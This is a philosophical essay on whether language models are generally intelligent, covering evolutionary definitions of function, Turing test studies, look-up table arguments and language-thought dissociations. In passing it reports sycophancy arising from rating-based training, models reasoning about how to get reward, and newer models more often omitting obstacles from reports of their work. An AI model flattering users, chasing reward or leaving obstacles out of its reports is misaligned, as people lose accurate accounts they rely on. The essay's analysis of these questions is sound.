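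The last case is about something with no history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body beside a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless concluded, in a passage Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*, that it "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place".

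In her 1989 paper, Millikan accepts a similar result for functions. The thing in an accidental double's chest does not have the function of pumping blood, however well it pumps. She compares it to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even if they know what "gold" means. A theoretical definition, such as "water is H2O", states what a thing is, even when our everyday way of recognizing it fails. She adds that in the real world nothing remotely so complex has lacked the right history, so present abilities are a reliable sign of function.

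This is a reasonable defense of a theory of function, and perhaps of a theory of meaning. It works less well for intelligence, which most people think of as an ability. If Davidson could lift a heavy suitcase or calm two quarreling colleagues, so could Swampman. A brain can also have the evolutionary history without the ability. A brain in a deep coma still has whatever functions evolution gave it, just as a diseased heart does, but the patient cannot coordinate with anyone.

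### The dilemma

Hargadon's definition therefore has a strict reading and a loose one, and neither gives him what he wants.

On a strict reading, only things with the right ancestry have an evolved function. A language model doesn't descend from the primates whose minds natural selection shaped, so it lacks the function however well it talks. Defining intelligence by that function would therefore exclude language models, even though the definition was meant to support the conclusion that they are intelligent.

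If the definition is read loosely, anything that produces the same effects has the function. Language models may qualify, but so might much simpler things. A traffic light coordinates thousands of drivers a day, and nobody considers it intelligent. To exclude it, a defender of the definition has to add that the coordination must come from understanding the situation and adjusting to it. That requirement brings the definition much closer to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and it has nothing to do with evolution. Without it, the definition just measures performance in one domain, as a chess rating does.

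Hargadon's defenders could point to artificial hearts. Once we know that hearts are for pumping, we can accept a plastic pump as a heart even though it didn't evolve. Evolution might likewise show which of the mind's many activities is the important one, and a machine could then count as intelligent by doing it. This is probably the fairest way to read Hargadon, because he calls the models "something new" rather than copies of human intelligence.

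But this version depends very little on evolution. In the seventeenth century, William Harvey discovered what the heart does by studying how blood moves, long before anyone knew about natural selection. And if new evidence proved that human intelligence had evolved entirely for finding food, language models would be no different, but someone who defined intelligence by its evolved function would have to stop calling them intelligent. Anyone unwilling to do so must have another reason for calling them intelligent.

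It can also be unclear which of a trait's effects is its function. Neander describes a gene that altered the shape of antelopes' hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The antelopes took up more oxygen, so they could move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture, ate better, resisted disease and left more offspring. Selection favored the gene for all of these effects, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they all seem to be part of its function.

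Social intelligence has a similar chain of effects. Someone notices how two rivals behave, works out what they are likely to do, forms an alliance, gets a larger share of the food and raises more children. Hargadon picks out the alliance, in the middle of the chain. But evolutionary history gives no reason to prefer it to the step before, in which the person draws a correct conclusion from evidence. A definition based on that earlier step would include truth and be close to Humphrey's.

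Hargadon can't get a single function from the causal-role account either. Cummins holds that a part has a function only relative to some ability of a larger system that we want to explain. The function of intelligence may be coordination if we want to explain how a band of hunters stays together, but it is something else if we want to explain how a person can find water or prove a theorem.

### Training as selection

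A language model has a history of its own that may resemble evolution. During pre-training, the first stage of training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next word or word fragment in a text. The program measures the error, called the loss, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes this process as a form of artificial selection and argues that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss.

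Training is an imperfect match for natural selection because it usually adjusts a single model little by little, with no population of rivals that reproduce or die out. Neander's definition, which refers to genes and ancestors, clearly doesn't apply. But Justin Garson has argued that selection can work by keeping some things and dropping others, without any copying, and philosophers have not agreed on how broadly to define selection. Cosmides and Tooby also define design broadly, saying that a feedback process designs a system if the system has its parts because of what those parts accomplish. Training fits that description well, so it is reasonable to accept that it gives models functions.

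Hargadon needs a different function, however. Pre-training rewards probable continuations of a text, so the selected effect at this stage is good prediction. If a false sentence is the likely continuation, pre-training does not penalize it for being false, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out.

Developers then usually fine-tune the model, often using people's ratings of its answers. According to the same paper, fine-tuning selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate, so producing appropriate ones becomes part of the model's function. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is more cautious, arguing that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning directs the models toward the beliefs people express in texts and ratings, not toward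 the world itself.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière argue that training can select internal states because they respond to particular conditions in the world, and that a model's words can then be about those conditions even if nobody interprets them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this kind of theory became credible through its application to animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. He argues that a language model's selection history is connected to the world through the human raters.

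Fine-tuning on ratings is the part of training most like social life, since a model succeeds by pleasing people. But winning people's approval is different from coordinating with them. A guest can charm everyone at dinner without helping them agree on where to meet the next day. If training selects for approval, then sycophancy, which Hargadon lists among the models' distortions, may be the selected function working normally.

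Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for succeeding at a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests. The selected effect might then be a working program or the reward itself. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes models more likely to reason about how to get the reward, instead of just behaving in ways that get it. So what training selects for is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

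We can also trace a model's purposes back to our own. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes how evolution optimized human beings, who optimized the training algorithm, which optimized the model. But functions change along such chains. A can opener's function is to open cans, even though the brain of the person who made it may have evolved for social life. Even a machine that people build to help them coordinate can lack intelligence, as the telephone does.

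If Hargadon drops the reference to human evolution, he could define intelligence as a system's ability to do well what its own selection process selected for. Language models would easily qualify, but so would a spam filter or a program that plays only Go. The definition is usable, but meeting it doesn't show that a system's intelligence is general.

### From "intelligent" to "generally intelligent"

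Cosmides and Tooby call this narrower kind of intelligence "dedicated intelligence". A system has it if the system is well designed for solving a fixed set of problems that its ancestors repeatedly faced. For example, a tick has a circuit that makes it drop from its tree when it smells butyric acid. Only mammals give off this acid, so the tick usually lands on an animal whose blood it can drink. The tick has no concept of a goal, but Cosmides and Tooby say that the circuit clearly shows dedicated intelligence.

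Dedicated systems can work very well within their range and fail just outside it. Human color vision corrects for changes in natural light, so a banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset, when the light is much redder. But red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown under the sodium lamps of a parking lot, which our ancestors never saw.

Cosmides and Tooby call the other kind improvisational intelligence. A system with it also has components designed to exploit conditions that are new, local or temporary. Their example is the !Kung San hunters of southern Africa, who tip their arrows with poison from a local beetle species that is toxic only as a larva. No instinct could contain this knowledge, because the connection between beetles and hunting holds in one place and not everywhere humans live. The hunters had to combine several facts about their own surroundings.

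People usually mean something like this second kind, improvisational intelligence, when they speak of general intelligence. Cosmides and Tooby write that it "is not simply dedicated social intelligence". They accept that humans have evolved abilities specialized for social life, but they reject the view that social competition alone explains what is distinctive about human intelligence. It seems to them that the understanding of causes hunter-gatherers show in getting food is as unusual among animals as human social life is.

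They support this with cases where people's social ability is much better or worse than their other abilities. Some people with autism have a normal IQ and reason well about machines, but cannot tell which of four candies a character wants from the direction of his gaze, although they can say which one he is looking at. Adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, can be good at judging what others are thinking but have great trouble with simple spatial tasks. Both conditions vary a great deal from person to person, so the contrast is less clear than these examples suggest, but it still makes it risky to infer broad ability from social ability.

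Cosmides and Tooby say that their definition of dedicated intelligence is hard to apply to human-made devices, which don't reproduce themselves, unless someone first specifies the machine's function. We can't use the evolutionary theory to determine what a language model's function is, so we can't use it to judge whether the model performs that function well. Cosmides and Tooby also apply the definition to particular systems within an organism, not to whole organisms. A bee forages among flowers extremely well but cannot navigate by the stars, and they think no single scale could capture both facts.

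They also treat truth as relevant. They endorse much of Steven Pinker's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach goals despite obstacles by means of decisions based on "rational (truth-obeying) rules". Pinker means rules that correspond to reality at least statistically. Someone who wants to split a log but keeps swinging the axe at empty air shows little intelligence. Hargadon may disagree with these writers, but he cannot rely on evolutionary psychology as a field to supply his definition.

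One part of their theory does help him. They suspect that improvisational intelligence arose when evolution combined many dedicated abilities and added ways to keep temporary or local information separate from what is generally true. If that is right, a machine might also become general by accumulating abilities. Its generality would depend on how many abilities it has and how well they work together, and conversational skill would be only one of those abilities.

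### Whether social life requires a general ability

A better reply for Hargadon, though he doesn't make it himself, is that social life isn't limited by fixed rules the way chess is. As Humphrey stressed, other people adapt as you deal with them, so no stock of ready-made responses will be enough. People also have to coordinate about everything else they do. To settle a quarrel over an irrigation ditch, a mediator needs to understand how water flows, how much each field needs and who promised what to whom. On this view, mastering social coordination requires a general ability, so the imaginary negotiator who cannot learn chess or plan a week of meals could not exist.

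Evolutionary theory lends this some support. Flinn and colleagues (2005) observe that many other species hunt, live on savannas and experienced the same climate changes, so these pressures alone do not easily explain why only humans developed such extraordinary abilities. Competition with other clever humans would be a pressure unique to our lineage. The observation is fair, but it counts less against explanations that combine ecological problems with culture and cooperation.

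The reply makes a testable claim about what social skill requires. If it is true, social skill should not vary independently of other abilities. Autism and Williams syndrome suggest that it can, at least in part, and so does the experiment in which small children far outperformed chimpanzees on social tasks but only matched them on physical ones. A defender could answer that these cases involve everyday social skill, and that mastering the open-ended kind is different. That is plausible, but it raises the standard a machine has to meet.

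A model would then have to coordinate with unfamiliar people whose aims conflict, under rules it has not met before and for long enough that they can adapt to it. Fluent replies to familiar requests would be weak evidence of general ability, because a system with a very large stock of such exchanges might produce them without it.

People learn to get along from a limited number of encounters, and perhaps only a general ability makes this possible for them. A model trained on far more conversation than anyone could hear in a lifetime might do equally well by other means. Cummins observed that a synthesizer and a bell can make similar sounds, but that we would not expect the same explanation for both. Yet he thought it plausible that a person and a machine solve a problem in substantially the same way when the explanation lies mostly in the way many simple operations fit together. Social coordination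 may well be such a case. To find out, researchers would have to examine how a model arrives at its responses as well as how good they are.

If all this evidence came in, it would be reasonable to call such a model generally intelligent because of its general ability, with its social skill as evidence of that ability. Under this reply, social coordination is therefore a *test* of general intelligence, possibly a very good one, but general intelligence is still defined by the general ability being tested.

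### How the definition scores

Carnap's standards offer another way to judge Hargadon's proposal. The strict version does badly on closeness to ordinary use because it would deny intelligence to every machine, even one that could do everything a human can. The loose version would let machines count as intelligent, but it does not easily cover the octopus, which most people consider intelligent although it usually lives alone.

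The definition is also inexact, because anyone using it has to decide which period of evolution counts and which link in the chain of effects. *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function* (Kingsbury, 2023) reports that many consider this account the most promising one, but also discusses a further difficulty that John Matthewson raised in 2020. Natural selection comes in degrees, while having a function apparently does not, so it is unclear how much selection is enough to give a trait a function.

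A historical definition ought to do best on fruitfulness. Millikan says she can ultimately defend hers only by giving examples of its usefulness, and she can cite its treatment of malfunction and the variety of things it covers, from kidneys to screwdrivers. Hargadon offers no comparable list, and his definition may even do some damage. If intelligence is by definition whatever evolved for social coordination, nobody could discover that it evolved for anything else, and his second premise is no longer a scientific claim. Humphrey objected to building usefulness into the definition of intelligence for much the same reason.

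A functional definition can be even simpler if it leaves out evolution. Carson Johnston's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* (Western University) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to carry out functions or activities flexibly and adaptively by interacting with its environment. A system that can do just one thing flexibly has some intelligence, and it has more if it can do more things. Johnston admits that the definition may be too undemanding to be useful as it stands. But it applies to humans, animals and machines on the same terms, and it allows for degrees of breadth. A language model that coordinated brilliantly but could do nothing else would count as intelligent only to a limited extent.

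## Conversation as evidence of intelligence

One argument for calling language models intelligent starts from how people judge each other. We decide that a colleague is intelligent by listening to her talk and watching her solve problems, without inspecting her brain. If a language model does both equally well, it seems unfair to demand more of it. This argument treats conversation as a sign of intelligence and doesn't rely on evolution or on any claim about what intelligence is for, so the objections to Hargadon's first premise don't apply. Its difficulty is that the same words can be better evidence of intelligence from one speaker than from another.

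### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. An interrogator in a separate room puts typed questions to a man and a woman to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he gave the woman's part to a man. In the version that most researchers use today, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

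Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast, though people sometimes treat the figure as a pass mark. The game itself judges the machine against how often the interrogator chooses wrongly when no machine is playing.

Turing did not define a machine that plays the imitation game well as intelligent. He considered the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting anyone to object. Rapaport (*Has AI Succeeded?*, 2026) notes that, apart from the title, the words "intelligence" and "intelligent" occur only once each in Turing's paper. He reads the game as a description of how people come to treat something as intelligent, which he thinks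 matters more than what intelligence really is. Turing also took seriously the possibility that a machine could think in a very unhuman way and play badly for that reason, so a poor result would not show that a machine cannot think.

The fairness argument appears in Turing's answer to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared the game to an oral examination, which reveals whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the poet answers that it wouldn't scan. The poet agrees that "a winter's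 day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the poet explains that "a winter's day" suggests a typical one. A student who had only memorized the poem would have trouble with these questions, because each depends on the previous answer.

Turing's sample questions include requests for a poem, a sum and a chess move. He liked the question-and-answer format because it could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The imitation game is therefore a test of broad ability conducted in language, and an interrogator who only makes small talk tests little of that ability.

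### Playing the game with current models

Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that a machine had passed the three-player game for the first time. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

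Two of the machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games, the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. In others, they also gave it the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older model, without the persona, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the human. If interrogators could not tell the difference, they would choose the machine about 50% of the time.

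| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over a real person, in nearly three out of four games. ELIZA's low score shows they were not just guessing.

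Five minutes is a short conversation, so *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added an experiment with 205 new participants and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, only marginally above chance. LLaMa-3.1 again scored 56%, and ELIZA scored 17%. Both language models still passed, but GPT-5's lead over real people was much smaller than GPT-4.5's.

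Few interrogators asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. Of the five-minute games, 61% included small talk and half included questions about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences, but only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. The reasons interrogators gave most often for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typo. One of the more reliable signs of a human was *not* knowing something. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Turing had foreseen part of this, since he expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid giving itself away. In his sample dialogue, the answer to 34957 plus 70764 comes after a 30-second pause and is wrong by 100.

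Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests how humanlike a machine seems, which is different from how intelligent it is. Their figures support this. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without the persona, yet its score doubled when it was told to act like a shy teenager. They point out that surface tricks alone can't explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it about half the time. This is a fair reply, but the human witnesses received no coaching, and Jones and Bergen accept that people might have done as well as the model if they had played the same part.

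The result also shows less social skill than it first seems to. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that takes. Working out what another person expects is a large part of dealing with people, and the researchers had done much of that for the model.

Who asks the questions matters as much as how long they have. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats and notices nothing odd, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for weaknesses. Most of the games were closer to friendly conversation, so they don't show how the same models would have done against specialists with several hours and a reason to win.

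### A case that goes beyond talk

Philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen base the fairness argument on much more than chat in their February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which Daily Nous discusses at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

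Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, explains that general intelligence has two dimensions. Breadth means ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. Chen and his colleagues insist that a generally intelligent system may make mistakes, lack some skills and work quite differently from a brain, because we call individual people generally intelligent although no one is perfect or has mastered every subject.

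They do not look for one decisive test. Evidence accumulates, as it does when we get to know a person, and they sort it into three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

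They judged that leading models had already reached the first two. They don't require the third, since hardly any human reaches it.

Conversation is only the lowest of these levels, so Chen and colleagues offer little support for the sufficiency claim.

They reply to critics who say that intelligence requires a body or autonomy. They answer the first objection by arguing that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and was no less intelligent for it. On autonomy, they concede that models do not form goals of their own, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start a task. But they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, and think such a system would still be intelligent.

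Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, finds both replies too quick. He says people who think a body is necessary usually mean that a general intelligence must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, as Hawking did all his life, not that it must have arms and legs. He adds that the alien on the radio seems *intelligent*, but the dispute is over whether it would be *generally* intelligent. On autonomy, he finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, which the oracle never does.

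The point about feedback is weaker against an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, because it does adapt to an environment, though a digital one. The point about goals is harder to settle by experiment. A person who only answered questions would seem odd and passive, but we might still think her brilliant, and people will disagree about whether her lack of goals makes her intelligence less general.

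### Which human tasks count

Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and his colleagues change their definition of general intelligence depending on the objection. They define it by what humans can do, but when a critic mentions human tasks that involve moving about in the physical world, they say the objection reflects an anthropocentric bias. Story argues that, by their own definition, an alien without a body might be intelligent but would lack general intelligence, because it could not do some of the things people do.

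They could answer that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows a few exceptions. Either answer is reasonable, but it requires some principle for excluding tasks other than that language models can't do them. Some physical tasks also require thought, such as when a plumber traces a leak by touch.

A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* raises a similar complaint about fairness. The four academics consider it unfair to expect a model to match number theorists at number theory *and* physicists at physics, since nobody has mastered both. The commenter replies that no human has a model's memory, data or energy supply either, and that a person with those resources would presumably do at least as well. The commenter likens the academics' argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing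 that we have achieved flight. This shows that a model's success may be less remarkable than a person's, but the academics' definition requires only that the model can do the tasks, which the analogy doesn't disprove. The commenter's objection is stronger under definitions that consider how much a system needs in order to learn.

The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself because human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. The objection is weaker than it seems, since a system could still have nearly all of these abilities. But a plain "yes" conveys little without a list of the abilities the system has.

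### The look-up table

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, posted a more basic objection at both sites, using an example that Ned Block made famous in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the example, a team of people writes down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and stores them all in a machine. When somebody types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any typed test of that length, but it only looks things up, and any intelligence its replies display belongs to the people who wrote them.

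Nobody could build this table. In the 15-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the interrogator. If there were just 1,000 sensible things an interrogator might type at each turn, the table would need a stored reply for every possible sequence of 11 messages, which is 1,000 to the 11th power, or 1 followed by 33 zeros. Writing them at a trillion replies a second would take about 30 trillion years, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

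Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because even an imaginary table shows that good answers alone don't amount to intelligence. He is right, provided the target is a *definition* of intelligence in terms of what a system does. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so one imaginary exception refutes it.

Evidence only has to be reliable in the cases that actually come up. No real conversational partner is a look-up table, so anything that talks well for an hour must produce its replies some other way. Maudlin goes further than he can justify when he claims that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. He assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and his colleagues deny.

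The example does show that how a system produces its replies can matter. Researchers have begun to study this in language models. A commenter at Leiter Reports mentions "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it. They help a model continue a pattern it first encountered in the user's message, which a store of old replies could not do. The commenter also cites work that casts doubt on whether models build a consistent picture of the world, and is less confident than Chen and his colleagues.

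### Performance and process

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus apply the point about process to real systems. They argue that good results on many tests can come from ever better statistical approximation, which they distinguish from intelligence. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that the pigeons could reason abstractly about people.

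A 2025 study compared how humans and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident answer anyway. The three critics conclude that the similar ratings hid a difference in how humans and models reached them.

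This is good evidence of a difference, but the researchers found it by looking at more behavior, including confidence and reasons as well as final ratings. Pigeons would also reveal their limits if the tests went far enough beyond sorting photographs. The standards that Quattrociocchi and colleagues set for general intelligence, including flexibility and reliability in unfamiliar situations, are also largely matters of performance. Their argument is strongest as a case for broader and less predictable tests, and it does not show that performance is the wrong kind of evidence.

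They also listed things that models could not yet do, and only part of that list is still accurate. Early in 2026, they wrote that models struggle with reasoning over long tasks. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reports that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The criticism no longer holds as a general statement, though most employers would not call a success rate of one half reliable.

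The criticism of AI mathematics has held up worst. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues discounted the proofs that models had found by then, partly because some of the problems had stayed open more through obscurity than difficulty. The invariant subspace problem, however, is well known. It asks whether a certain kind of operation on an infinite-dimensional space always maps some smaller part of that space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes how an internal model at the AI company Anthropic settled this decades-old question with a counterexample.

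The complaint that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set their tasks is still partly true. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026), OpenAI's personal agents can now browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, but they do so through a user's accounts and on that user's behalf.

Reliability remains a weakness. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, acknowledges that in two tests its new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap supports the suspicion that high scores overstate how well models do elsewhere. It is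 unclear whether current models are still as overconfident about news sources, because that comparison used older models.

### What a speaker's history changes

Maudlin's second point doesn't depend on the look-up table. He argues that the same words can justify different conclusions depending on what we know about how the speakers came about. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough, even though the apple looked the same.

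We know that a human speaker has a normal human brain and, in most settings, no hidden help. We also know that engineers trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing to produce similar text. Maudlin says that taking these facts into account isn't prejudice. He would find intelligence much more plausible in a silicon-based alien that said the same things, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

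Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point exact:

*odds of intelligence after the conversation = odds before × (probability of such talk from an intelligent speaker ÷ probability of such talk from an unintelligent one)*

Suppose that an intelligent speaker of any kind would talk this well 90% of the time. An unintelligent human without help might manage it one time in a thousand, so the conversation multiplies the odds that a human speaker is intelligent by 900. An unintelligent machine that had trained on billions of conversations might manage it 45% of the time, so the same conversation only doubles the odds for a machine. These numbers are invented, and the machine's 45% is the one in dispute. But they show how a person can be fair, by applying the same rule to everybody, and still draw a much stronger conclusion from a human's words than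 from a machine's.

Vannacci raises a related objection in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, calling the symmetry between human minds and language models fictitious. But knowing how engineers built a model is different from knowing how it works. Bergen, the linguist among the four, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. So the training history is a reason to consider imitation as an explanation, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is right.

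Someone who suspects that a machine is only imitating intelligence can ask it better questions or examine its internal workings. Models' training text contains many descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, and Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify the machine. A smooth answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because imitation would produce it too. A correct solution to a hard problem that nobody had solved before is much stronger evidence, because there was no solution to imitate. For this reason, the expert level in Chen and his colleagues' scheme matters more than the conversational one. What researchers find inside the machine could also make it seem more or less likely to be intelligent.

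The strength of a conversation as evidence of *general* intelligence also depends on the range of subjects it covers. Someone who spends an hour talking to a model about a quarrel with her sister learns something about how it handles quarrels, but very little about whether it can plan a budget or follow a proof.

The formula also shows why conversation cannot define intelligence. If being intelligent simply meant talking in this way, no unintelligent speaker could do it. The probability in the second half of the ratio would be zero, and no fact about a speaker's history, training or inner workings could make any difference. Those facts plainly do matter. For example, a student's answers are weaker evidence of intelligence if we discover that the student was reading them from a phone.

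## Whether mastering language brings the ability to think

Some people argue that current models are generally intelligent because language, unlike chess or face recognition, cannot be mastered without also learning to reason and learning a great deal about the world. If they are right, any brilliant negotiator must also be able to plan a week of meals, and a fluent machine would need no further test of general intelligence. Evidence on this comes from patients who lost language but kept their other abilities, or the reverse, and from the history of language models, which became fluent several years before they became good at mathematics.

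### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

In September 2026, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The term means that a system that masters the task gains a much broader ability. It resembles a term in computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if solving it would make it possible to solve all the others.

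Agüera y Arcas told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He treats generality and level of skill as independent. He thinks the first large language models were already general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman at only one thing.

Agüera y Arcas had made the case in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, written with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. It lists five ways in which the models of that year were general. The models covered any topic people had written about online, performed many kinds of task, handled images and sometimes sound, worked in dozens of languages, and could follow instructions for a task that was new to them. The last of these matters most for the argument. One example is a request for "equiantonyms", defined in the request as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give"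 and "take". Nobody trains a model to find equiantonyms, but a model that can apply the definition can look for them.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn against equating fluency with intelligence. They call this mistake the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after a film character whom people take seriously only because he looks the part. Their evidence for generality is the range of tasks that models could do, and they limit that claim to tasks that people can pose and answer in words and can score. So the best-known defenders of this argument don't claim that fluency is enough for general intelligence. They think that learning language produced the models' other abilities, and their evidence would not cover a model that talked well and could do nothing else.

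### What it takes to predict a last line

The argument depends on how models learn. Suppose a detective story has four suspects, Anna, Boris, Clara and Dev, whose host is murdered between nine and ten in the evening. Boris and Clara play cards together from half past eight until eleven. Anna's train is late and reaches the village at twenty past ten. The story ends with the inspector saying "The murderer is", followed by a name.

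Grammar allows all four names. To favor Dev, a model has to keep track of who was where, compare the times and rule out three people. Pre-training rewards it for doing so, because the usual measure of error at each word is

*error = −log₂(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)*

A model that can only narrow the answer to four names gives each a probability of 1/4, and its error is 2 bits. A model that works out that the answer is Dev, and gives that name a probability of 95%, has an error of about 0.07 bits. Training strengthens whatever in the model reduces the error, which in this case includes working out the answer.

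The same applies to proofs. An odd number can be written as 2*k* + 1, and its square is 4*k*(*k* + 1) + 1. Either *k* or *k* + 1 is even, so 4*k*(*k* + 1) is a multiple of 8. Dividing the square of an odd number by 8 therefore leaves a remainder of ... Any number would be grammatical here, but someone who has followed the steps knows that it is 1.

Text prediction can teach reasoning in this way, but it may not, because a model may find shortcuts. The proof above appears in many textbooks, so a model could remember the ending. In detective stories, the culprit is often the character who seemed least suspicious, so a model could guess the name without following the clues.

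The incentive to reason is also small. In an 80,000-word novel, solving the murder saves about 1.9 bits on a single word, which averages roughly one forty-thousandth of a bit per word, while grammar helps at nearly every word. Smaller inferences, such as working out whom "she" refers to, help in many places, so the real incentive is larger than this figure. Still, we should expect text prediction to teach grammar early and thoroughly, and long chains of reasoning late and unevenly.

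A *perfect* predictor of text would have to reason about everything people write about, since any failure to reason would cause an error somewhere. In that ideal sense, language is probably AGI-complete. But a model can become very fluent while its predictions are still far from perfect, and the argument doesn't establish anything definite about what such a model can do.

### People who lose one and keep the other

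Aphasia is a loss of language, typically after a stroke. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review cases of severe aphasia in which people have lost much of their command of words and grammar. Some of these patients can still solve mathematical problems, reason about logic and causes, find their way around, and understand what another person believes. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, add that some can also play chess. The researchers who studied these patients checked that the damage affected language itself, not just hearing or the muscles used in speech.

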